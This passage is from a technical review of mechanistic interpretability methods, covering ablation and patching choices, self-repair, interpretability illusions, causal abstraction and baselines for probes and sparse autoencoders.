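Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested this same circuit with different ablation methods. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. Ablating connections instead gave much higher scores. At the token positions named in the original explanation, the median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model does. Ablating at every token position lowered the scores, as did resample ablation, and some versions of the test gave scores below 0%.

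The score depends even on whether one averages before or after dividing. In an invented example with two prompts, the full model's logit differences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 2 and 1. Averaging the logit differences first gives 1.5 / 2.25, or 67%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (50% + 200%) / 2, or 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which also gave the lower score on the real prompts. Scores for individual prompts varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, so a circuit that matches the model on average can still fail to match it on many prompts.

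Some of this variation arises because different ablations remove different information. Miller and colleagues give the example of a Tracr network, compiled from a known program, that calculates what share of the earlier characters are "x". The network uses one connection only for the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit, but resample ablation replaces it with identical information, so the connection doesn't count. Three automatic methods for finding circuits seemed to make mistakes on this network, but they recovered the circuit perfectly when the correct circuit was defined using the same kind of ablation as the methods.

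For GPT-2 small, zero ablation is suitable for studying how the model predicts that a name comes next, and mean ablation for studying how it picks the right name. But the difference between these questions doesn't explain all the variation in scores. The score also rose when Miller and colleagues used more prompts to calculate the mean, which doesn't change the question. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same method, so readers can't safely compare the percentages those studies report.

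### The choice of corruption and score

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found similar problems in using patching to find important parts of a model. They compared corrupting a prompt by adding random noise to the numbers that represent the key words with corrupting it by swapping in similar words, such as "Colosseum" for "Eiffel Tower". With noise, factual recall in GPT-2 XL seemed to depend heavily on neuron layers around layer 16. With swapped words, the peak effect was two to five times smaller and hard to see.

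The researchers suspect that noise breaks the mechanism under study as well as removing information. On normal indirect-object prompts, the name-mover heads give the right name an average of 0.58 of their attention. When the researchers swapped a name, the heads behaved the same way with the names' roles reversed. When they added noise, the heads split their attention almost evenly, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads then repaired only about half of the logit difference, compared with all of it after a swap.

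The choice of score can make an experiment miss a part of the model. One of the two negative name movers lowers the probability of the right answer. In the corrupted run, that probability already averaged only 3%, so no head could lower it by more than 3 percentage points. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which here meant a fall of 2.7 points. The negative head lowered the probability by only 2.2 points, so they didn't detect it. They did detect it when they used the logit difference, which has no lower limit.

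The result also depends on which word researchers corrupt. Zhang and Nanda found at most one of the three name movers when they changed the second "John", but they found all three with almost every version of the method when they changed "Mary" and the first "John".

They recommend swapped words and the logit difference, but they don't dismiss results obtained with noise as illusions. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, swapping words gave the sharper peak. Different corruptions also trace different information. Changing the second "John" shows how the model works out which name to choose, while changing the names themselves shows where it handles them. One version of the test can miss a head that is important to the mechanism, so a single patching experiment is poor evidence that a part is irrelevant.

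### When other parts compensate

Wang and colleagues expected the model to fail when they removed all three name movers, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads started copying the name. Anyone who relied on that ablation alone would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from DeepMind. They measured each layer's direct effect, which is what the layer itself adds to the score of the model's top answer. They also measured its total effect, which is how much ablating the layer changes that score once later layers have responded. The total effect should normally be at least as large as the direct effect, since an ablation can also disrupt later layers, but on 1,209 factual prompts it was usually smaller. In one example, ablating attention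 layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. For middle layers, such responses restored about 70% of the lost score.

Wang and colleagues suggested that models learn to do this because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But the Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

Some of the compensation occurs because later neurons stop counteracting the ablated part. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the score for "Paris", and later neurons respond by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both effects, so the score falls by only 0.3, even though no other part has taken over the head's job. McGrath and colleagues found many late neuron layers that lower the leading answer's score, and that lower it less after an ablation.

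In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) attribute another part of self-repair to the ablation itself. Before a model computes its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. Rushing and Nanda studied one head of a small Pythia model on the tokens where the head had the largest direct effect. Ablating it reduced the divisor on 91% of those tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. They roughly estimate that this effect accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair across models.

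Researchers have also tested individual heads on ordinary text and found self-repair in several families of models. It was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the score rose after an ablation. So researchers can't correct for self-repair by multiplying every result by a fixed number.

Rushing and Nanda argue that circuit research can still work despite this problem, because a few parts usually matter so much more than the rest that they stand out even when compensation hides much of their effect. The risk of overlooking a part is greatest when its importance is borderline, or on narrow tasks where compensation may be complete. They recommend avoiding zero ablation, holding the rescaling step fixed, or using path patching. These methods help with side effects of the ablation, but holding the rescaling fixed doesn't stop another head from taking over.

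Recent work suggests that layers often cancel part of each other's output even when nobody intervenes. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer in the first two-thirds of the network tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite directions. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match.

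The pattern was absent in GPT-2, the model family in which researchers found the indirect-object circuit. It was also absent at the start of training, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it. In models that have the pattern, ablating a layer removes that layer's contribution and also changes the next layer's correction. An ablation's effect in GPT-2 may therefore be a poor guide to its effect in a newer model.

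### Patching a direction can open a new pathway

Researchers who think that features are directions often patch a single direction instead of a whole component. Distributed alignment search, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds this direction by adjusting a candidate until patching it changes the model's answer in the desired way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this search can succeed by activating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

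They illustrate the problem with a tiny network that copies its input x. It first computes three numbers, (x, 0, x), then outputs twice the second plus the third, ignoring the first. An input of 1 gives (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Only the third number carries the input to the output, so patching it from the second run into the first correctly changes the output from 1 to 5.

Patching along a direction that mixes the first and second numbers equally gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This patch looks just as successful, although the network never uses this route. The first number is disconnected, meaning it varies with the input but can't affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning it can affect the output but never varies. Patching along the mixture uses the variation in the first number to activate the second.

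Makelov and colleagues then looked for the position signal in GPT-2 small, which steers the name movers away from one of the two names. They searched for one direction in the neurons of layer 8, where Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution, and another in the residual stream after that layer. At least three-quarters of the dimensions in the neurons' activations have no effect on the layer's output, which leaves plenty of disconnected variation that a misleading direction can include.

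| What the researchers patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All the neurons in the layer | −8% | 0% |
| The direction found in the neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of more than 100% means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average. The direction in the neurons lost most of its effect when the researchers removed a part of it that shouldn't matter, and patching the whole layer slightly improved the model's performance instead of reducing it. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks.

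Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these results as facts about how networks spread information across many neurons. They also argue that the test can reject a good direction. In the tiny network, they took the direction for the third number, which carries the real signal, and removed its disconnected part. The patch then produced 1.8 instead of 5.

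That figure depends on whether we rescale the direction after removing part of it. The removal makes the direction shorter, and the patching formula assumes a length of 1. If we restore the length, the patch produces 5 again. But the misleading direction also produces 5 after the same treatment, so the test can't tell the two apart in this network. The example shows that the test isn't a general definition of an illusion, but it doesn't explain the results in GPT-2.

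Wu, Geiger and colleagues have a stronger objection to the evidence from GPT-2. Patching the neurons changed only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as finding nothing. A large percentage fall in the logit difference can also be trivial. If the probability of the correct name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about half but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several parts of a model often contribute to the same task, so three parts with effects of this size could together change the answer.

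Both teams found that the residual stream after layer 8 carries the position signal, but they disagree about whether a successful patch shows that the model uses what was patched. A dormant route may be good enough for controlling the output. For explaining ordinary behaviour, though, the whole-layer patch result is hard to dismiss, because replacing all the neurons' activations on one prompt with their activations on another didn't push the model towards the wrong name.

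The reply also complicates the original circuit. Wang and colleagues had named heads 6 and 10 in layer 8 as S-inhibition heads. Wu, Geiger and colleagues agree that these two matter most in that layer, but intervening on a direction confined to them changed the answer as predicted less than 20% of the time. They needed the layer's other heads to get the full effect.

### Finding a fact and editing it

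A successful edit does not necessarily confirm a patching result. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used patching to argue that GPT models recall facts in particular neuron layers, and then changed individual facts by editing the weights there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) examined whether the two results were connected. According to Makelov and colleagues' summary of the finding, the same kind of edit can work on weights that supposedly don't contain the fact.

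Hase and colleagues point out that a successful edit at a location doesn't show that edits work better where patching gives a stronger result, that researchers had to edit there, or that it was the best place to edit. Many studies had used successful edits to validate their claims about location without checking any of these three things.

Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation. They show that patching one direction in a neuron layer is roughly equivalent to a small edit of the layer's weights, so an edit can also work by opening a dormant pathway. Wu, Geiger and colleagues object that the supporting experiment trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction could simply return the other prompt's answer, and it would probably fail on any other fact. This criticism of the experiment is fair, and it also shows why changing one answer is weak evidence about where a model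 stores a fact. Other studies had found that editing a fact often fails to change the facts that should follow from it.

The original claim about location may also have been too strong. Meng and colleagues corrupted prompts with noise and restored several neighbouring layers at once. Zhang and Nanda found that restoring layers together gave a peak effect 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone. However, even a correct claim about location might not predict where edits work, because a later layer can override a fact that an earlier one supplied. The mismatch therefore doesn't refute the patching result, but it means researchers can't use a successful edit to confirm it.

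### Tests for whole circuits and for specificity

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns the requirements for a good circuit into statistical tests. The tests measure how far a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, how far the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit is minimal. The paper applies them to six published circuits. The synthetic circuits, which people had built into a model, met the criteria, so the standard can be met at least in purpose-built circuits. Circuits that researchers had discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees.

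Researchers also define minimality in different ways. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* requires that removing any single part make the circuit match the model less well. Wang and colleagues allowed themselves to remove other heads before checking whether a given head made a difference. The stricter condition can exclude a part that the model uses if another part does the same job. The looser one can admit parts that hardly matter, and some heads in the indirect-object circuit passed with an effect of about 1% of the original logit difference.

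None of these criteria directly tests whether an intervention affects only the behaviour it is supposed to explain. For example, damaging a part that handles all names would impair the indirect-object task, even though the part isn't specific to that task. *When Circuits Are Too Broad* (ICML 2026) proposes a set of negative controls called "mechanistic unit tests", after the small checks programmers run on individual pieces of code.

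The protocol has four checks. The effect should survive rewording that doesn't change the task, such as replacing "store" with "park". It should disappear on matched negatives, which are prompts that look similar but shouldn't involve the mechanism. The intervention should leave other abilities intact, and it should beat simple alternatives with the same budget. Wang and colleagues used similar reasoning when they added an extra sentence about John as a control, although they were changing the prompts, not intervening on the heads.

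Researchers then plot the intended effect against the unintended damage at different intervention strengths. Suppose one intervention changes 70% of the target answers and 40% of unrelated ones, while another changes 60% and 5%. The second is much better evidence of a specific mechanism, even though it changes fewer target answers.

A controlled case study and a small pilot on distilgpt2, a smaller version of GPT-2, showed that testing an intervention only on the target behaviour can miss lexical and negation failures. An intervention on a supposed sentiment feature would have both failures if the feature responded to the word "good" wherever it appeared, including in "not good". The pilot is too small to show how often published circuits have these failures.

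## Can incompatible explanations pass the same tests?

Two different circuits can both reproduce a model's behaviour and pass the same patching tests. Whole algorithms can also be rival explanations in this way, as the matrix and coset accounts of group operations were. Researchers use a term from statistics, calling an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that fits the available evidence.

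Logic gates give a small example. XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and an engineer can build it in at least two ways:

first circuit: (A or B) and not (A and B)

second circuit: (A and not B) or (B and not A)

| A | B | First circuit: "A or B", "not (A and B)" | Second circuit: "A and not B", "B and not A" | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
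| 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The two circuits have identical outputs, but measuring their intermediate steps distinguishes them. The two middle rows have the same intermediate values in the first circuit and different ones in the second.

Looking inside a neural network is less decisive, because its neurons produce numbers like 0.37 and the researcher must decide which count as 0 and which as 1. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes "or" with a cutoff of 0.25, but "and" with a cutoff of 0.75.

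### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to let the researchers list the possible explanations and test them. Their main example was a network that learned XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

They ran two searches. The first started from circuits. They ran every possible part of the network on its own and kept the parts that still computed XOR perfectly. Then they listed, layer by layer, every logic gate that fitted each neuron's activations in these circuits. The second search used the two XOR circuits above as the algorithms and looked for neurons that could carry out their intermediate steps. A match counted only if swapping activations between inputs always changed the network's output as the algorithm predicted.

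| What was not unique | What they found in one network |
|---|---|
| The circuit | 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly |
| The interpretation of a circuit | 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, on average |
| The algorithm | Perfect matches for both algorithms they tried |
| The algorithm's location | 159 perfect matches in total, in different sets of neurons |

There are so many explanations partly because the choice of cutoff can change which function a neuron appears to compute. In another XOR network, one neuron computed "not both" with a cutoff of −0.003 and "neither" with a cutoff of 0.321, and each reading led to a valid explanation of the whole circuit.

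As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

These totals overstate the real disagreement. The circuit criterion allows a circuit that only adds a spare connection to another one. In the second XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas and found perfect matches for four. Two of the four use the same neurons with the labels 0 and 1 swapped, and the other two are longer versions that repeat a check. A reader could fairly call all four the same algorithm. But the algorithm's location is still ambiguous, because either of two neurons could supply the "or" step.

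It isn't clear what this implies for language models. Méloux and colleagues found more explanations in larger networks but fewer when they trained a network on several logic gates at once. A language model is both much larger and trained on far more tasks. They also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

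### Matching a network to an algorithm

The swapping test comes from the theory of causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if matching interventions on the two have matching effects. To check this, researchers need a map from the network's activations to the values of the algorithm's variables.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The task presents two pairs of objects and asks whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. A natural algorithm has two intermediate variables. B1 is 1 if the first pair matches, B2 is 1 if the second pair matches, and the answer is "yes" if B1 equals B2.

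Geiger and colleagues also describe a small handmade network for this task. Two of its neurons correspond to B1, with activations

max(0, x1 − x2) and max(0, x2 − x1)

where x1 and x2 are the objects in the first pair, written as 0 or 1. The two activations are equal only when the pair matches.

An interchange intervention is a kind of activation patching, so it needs two inputs:

| | First pair | Second pair | B1 | B2 | Answer | The two neurons for B1 |
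|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base input | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | No | 0, 1 |
| Source input | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | No | 0, 0 |
| Base input with B1 from the source | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes | 0, 0 |

The algorithm predicts that moving B1 from the source to the base will change the answer to "yes". The researcher copies the activations 0 and 0 into the network's run on the base input, and the network does answer "yes". The answer to both original inputs was "no", so the intervention can't have worked by carrying over the source's answer. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps in which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

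Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, swaps activations that should be interchangeable if an explanation is right. If only B1 matters about the first pair, the network should perform as well as before when researchers replace the activations for "0, 0" with those for "1, 1". If its performance drops, the explanation has left something out.

Trained networks are rarely as tidy as the handmade one. Geiger and others had earlier trained a network on the same task and found no set of neurons that matched B1 or B2. They found a match after rotating the space of activations so that each variable corresponded to certain directions in it. Distributed alignment search looks for such a rotation, which makes the map from variables to activations part of the hypothesis.

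### When the map does the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if researchers allow any reversible map, however complicated. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

| Condition | How realistic it is |
|---|---|
| The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on | True of text |
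| Every layer has different activations for different inputs | Almost certain in a transformer with random weights, ignoring rounding |
| Some activations in each layer lead to each possible output | Can fail in theory, but seems to hold in practice |
| The algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in order | Likely for reasonable algorithms and large networks |
| The network solves the task | Usually true of networks that people choose to explain |

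The result relies mainly on the second and third conditions. If a layer's activations differ for every input, they contain enough information to compute the value of any variable in any algorithm. If every possible output has activations that produce it, then for each swap there are activations that produce the answer the algorithm requires. A complicated enough map can therefore link the activations to the algorithm's variables, whatever the network normally does. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting.

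Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing complexity on the task with two pairs. With rotations, IIA fell sharply in the network's third layer, which would suggest that B1 and B2 are easier to find in earlier layers. With non-linear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex map still reached over 80% IIA on a network with random weights, which the theorem doesn't cover because random networks fail its last condition.

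They then used the indirect-object task and Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the two names came back in the same order or in reverse. Only models with at least 160 million parameters learned the task, but non-linear maps scored 100% on untrained models of every size. As the 410-million-parameter model trained, the scores for rotations followed its performance much more closely than the scores for non-linear maps did.

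Sutter and colleagues also trained non-linear maps on sentences with one set of names and tested them on sentences with other names. IIA was low, so the maps had not captured anything as general as the order of the names.

Some of the maps that the theorem guarantees are also hard to find. A third algorithm for the task with two pairs stayed at about 50% even with non-linear maps, probably because the maps were too small. A low score is therefore weak evidence that no suitable map exists, just as a high score from a very flexible map is weak evidence that a network uses a given algorithm.

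### Two reasons why explanations multiply

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes underspecification, where many explanations fit the data and the data don't show which is right, from a second problem that calls for a different remedy. Underspecification mainly affects methods that fit a model to activations, such as probes and sparse autoencoders. For example, Joshi and colleagues point out that someone can mix an autoencoder's features in any reversible way and reconstruct the activations equally well. One solution might have separate features for speech and music, and another might blend them. The penalty for using many features narrows the choice but doesn't guarantee a single answer.

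Overdetermination is a property of the network, where several pathways are each enough to produce the same behaviour, like the two heads that could each supply "Paris". It mainly affects causal methods such as ablation and circuit discovery. In the paper's example, an input X is 0 or 1, two parts A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. A circuit with only A, only B, or both reproduces the output perfectly.

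Researchers can reduce underspecification by allowing fewer explanations, for instance by limiting a probe's complexity. That doesn't help with the two copies, because a preference for small circuits rules out the circuit containing both A and B, which is the only complete description, and leaves a tie between the circuit with only A and the one with only B. Another intervention does help. If researchers set A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0, so it fails. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way.

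Further tests of this kind can only shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly. But in a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the pathways, especially if some pathways are active only in certain contexts. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) traces the difficulty to the habit of treating low-level parts as the variables of an explanation. Treating A and B as one variable, "the copy of X", removes the tie, but it also loses the information that disabling one copy won't stop the behaviour.

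The spare "or" neuron in the XOR network looks like overdetermination. Unlimited maps create a problem closer to underspecification, because they allow too many explanations.

### Ways to narrow the choice

The most direct answer to Sutter and colleagues is to restrict the maps, usually to rotations and other linear functions. There is some reason to do this, since later parts of a network can easily read linearly stored information. But the restriction assumes that networks store information linearly. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store them non-linearly, which a linear map would miss. As of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case for a causal variable in a pretrained large language model. Sutter and colleagues suggest using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear features, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity. They admit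 that they have no principled way to weigh the two, and that researchers who worked on probes never settled the same question.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but draw a different conclusion from it. Philosophers have long known that if the rules for mapping are loose enough, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm even when the map is very complicated, because the map gives real control over the network. But they deny that every true claim of this kind is a good explanation, because a good explanation should also predict what the system will do in new cases. For example, a child who really compares the two relations should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. The low scores on new names are a failure to predict new cases, so testing a map on new kinds of input can expose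 a bad explanation without banning non-linear maps.

Another option is to choose between explanations as scientists choose between theories. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi compile a list of explanatory virtues from four philosophical accounts of explanation. They compare four interpretability methods and find that the field often neglects simplicity and unification (explaining many things with a few principles). Preferring simpler explanations would rule out the XOR formulas that repeat a check. It wouldn't help choose between two neurons that do the same job, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron justifies rejecting an otherwise different explanation.

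*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) adds requirements on the intermediate steps. It treats an explanation as a program that runs alongside the network. The program's intermediate values must match the network's, and the output must stay the same when researchers replace part of the network with the corresponding part of the program. Both conditions must hold for each step alone and for all the steps up to any given point, which makes four axioms. The cumulative versions matter because errors can build up. If each of ten steps is wrong on 1% of inputs, the whole chain could be wrong on up to 10%.

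Researchers can estimate these error rates from a sample of inputs, so the tests require little computation. Palumbo and colleagues point out that the analysis of modular addition included evidence about single steps but not about how their errors combine. They also criticise IIA and causal scrubbing for comparing outputs without directly checking the steps in between. They applied the axioms to the modular addition analysis and to a small transformer that determines whether a set of logical conditions on five variables can all be true at once. According to their explanation, the transformer processes the conditions and then tests different assignments of true and false to the variables.

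An explanation that reaches the right output by the wrong steps would fail the axioms, but more than one explanation could still pass. The consistency rule that Méloux and colleagues used to interpret circuits is essentially the axiom about matching single steps, and tens of thousands of interpretations satisfied it. The replacement tests would probably rule out some of them. Palumbo and colleagues describe the axioms as necessary but perhaps not sufficient.

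*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) takes a similar view of causal abstraction. It also argues that a yes-or-no definition fits partial explanations poorly, which are the norm for language models. Approximate versions of the theory exist, and IIA is already a matter of degree, but a score of 90% doesn't show whether the algorithm is slightly wrong everywhere or badly wrong on a tenth of the inputs.

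### How much uniqueness a claim needs

The pragmatic reply is to accept several explanations, as pluralists do, as long as each one lets researchers predict and control the network's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, whose two standard formulations describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

The comparison with mechanics works only if the explanations agree everywhere that matters. The two formulations of mechanics agree on every case, but two explanations of a network may agree only on the tested inputs. Joshi and colleagues make this objection to pragmatic interpretability. Success on a test task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on that task but fail on the real goal.

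In their position paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Joshi and colleagues propose that researchers first decide what a claim requires and state the exact quantity they want to know, its rung on Pearl's causal hierarchy, and which explanations their evidence leaves open. The acceptable amount of ambiguity depends on the use. A classifier may need only a representation that keeps two classes separable by a straight boundary. Steering a model may require the right group of directions for a concept, but not each separate direction, and editing one fact may require the individual elements.

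Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims, the highest rung, to be largely unverifiable at present. That seems too pessimistic for simple cases. A researcher can run a network twice on the same prompt, changing one activation the second time, whereas a doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient. It is harder to decide what should stay fixed and whether the changed activation represents the concept in the claim.

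The pragmatic reply is enough for a claim about control, such as "this intervention makes the model refuse these prompts", because the claim holds even if another intervention would work as well. A prediction about new inputs needs more support, because explanations that match on the test set may give different predictions elsewhere. The best protection against this is a test like the one Sutter and colleagues ran with new names.

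Claims about location need interventions on possible alternative pathways, because neither simplicity nor a linear map would reveal a second copy like B.

The claim that a network implements a particular algorithm is the hardest to support. Researchers would have to fix the permitted maps before seeing the results, check the intermediate steps, and put serious rival explanations through the same tests. If several explanations pass, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one. For the second XOR network, researchers could simply report that the network combines "or" with "not both", and that either of two neurons can supply the "or".

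## Do findings beat chance and simple baselines?

In 2009, Craig Bennett and other neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where activity seemed to predict what the photographs showed. A scan divides a brain into thousands of small volumes, and the analysis tested each one separately without correcting for the number of tests. If 10,000 volumes contain only noise and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of passing, about ten will pass. With the correction, the effect disappears.

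*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tests interpretability methods on a version of BERT with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, broke each layer's activations into components, and checked whether each component correlated with the review's sentiment. Some correlations passed the usual threshold for significance, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance, even though the network had never been trained.

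Correcting for multiple tests removes the correlations but doesn't explain why the probe works. Even a random network produces different activations for "great" and "terrible", so a probe trained on labelled reviews can learn which words go with which label. The probe then gets its information about sentiment from the labels, not from the network.

The paper separates four ways in which an interpretability result can fail:

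| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on chance, or on many uncorrected tests | The salmon |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly | A linear map for information stored non-linearly |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | The 85 perfect circuits in one XOR network |
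| Mismatch between measure and claim | The researcher measures one thing and makes a claim about another | A probe reads sentiment, and the researcher concludes that the network computes it |

The random BERT shows both estimation error and a mismatch. Ordinary statistics can deal with estimation error, and comparison with random networks exposes many mismatches, but neither helps much with non-identifiability.

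### Testing against random networks

The randomisation tests for saliency maps compared a trained network with a random one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a significance test. The researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B random ones, then calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

Suppose a researcher compares a trained network with 99 random ones, and 2 of the random networks score at least as high as the trained one. Then p = (2 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.03. If the trained network were no different from the others, it would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100, so it would have a 3% chance of finishing in the top three. The test works with any number of random networks, but with 20 the lowest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

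A low p-value doesn't show that training made much difference. In a hypothetical example, guessing gives 50% accuracy, a probe on a typical random network reaches 80%, and a probe on the trained network reaches 90%. The trained network might beat every random one, with p = 0.01, but 30 of its 40 points above guessing can be had without training.

The paper reports three experiments of this kind, each with 100 random networks. For sentiment in film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT easily beat guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random versions. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the random versions. The third experiment tested how well a probe on Pythia-160m could predict a place's latitude and longitude from its name. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation. Adding random layers reduced this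 to about 38% by the end of the network, and the trained network was clearly better than that by its final layers.

Individual words reveal a lot about whether a review is positive, so this task leaves little room for a trained network to do better than a random one. The sentiment result therefore doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. Similarly, saliency maps of a lone handwritten digit couldn't separate trained networks from random ones. The paper suggests trying a property that can't be read so directly from the words.

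The choice of null model also determines what the test can show. The place-name experiment kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above, so it measured what those layers add. Shuffling the labels tests whether there is any association. Randomly rotating the activations can test a claim that individual neurons are special, but it can't test a linear probe because it preserves everything the probe can read.

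### Control tasks for probes

A probe can also score well by memorising. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Suppose the real task is to label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. In the control task, every distinct word gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears, so "dog" might always have tag 17. Nothing about language predicts these tags, and a probe can only get them right by memorising which word has which tag. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

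selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If a linear probe and a larger probe both score 97% on the real task but 70% and 92% on the control, their selectivity is 27 and 5 points. The larger probe's 97% is much weaker evidence about the network, because that probe could have learned most of the answers by itself. Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes of ELMo, a language model older than BERT, had low selectivity. Measuring selectivity could also change conclusions about which layer best represents parts of speech. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate, but probes on its second layer were more selective.

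A high control score shows only that a probe could have memorised the real task. Control tasks test the probe by changing the labels, so they don't replace tests that keep the labels and use a random network. A linear probe for sentiment could be very selective and still do just as well on a BERT with random weights as on the trained one.

### The first evidence for sparse autoencoders

Researchers choose a concept before they train a probe, but sparse autoencoders are supposed to find features that nobody has named yet, so it is less obvious what baseline they should have to beat.

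*Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), by Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, made the first influential case for sparse autoencoders. They used one to decompose a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer into more than 4,000 dictionary entries, including some for DNA sequences, Hebrew and legal language. For a few entries, they checked how closely the activation followed the property it supposedly represented, whether changing the activation had the expected effect on the output, and whether a second model contained a similar feature. In a blind comparison, a rater found the entries much easier to interpret than neurons. Scores for automatically written labels also distinguished the trained transformer from one with random weights.

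*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), from the same company, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of up to 34 million entries. The best-known entry responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, although the autoencoder had been trained only on activations from text. When the researchers fixed this entry's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Other entries responded to deception, flattery or security flaws in code.

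The response to photographs is hard to dismiss as a product of the training text, and steering shows that the direction affects the output. But these are examples selected from millions of entries, so they don't show that most entries are like them or that a simpler method couldn't have found them.

### Features in random networks

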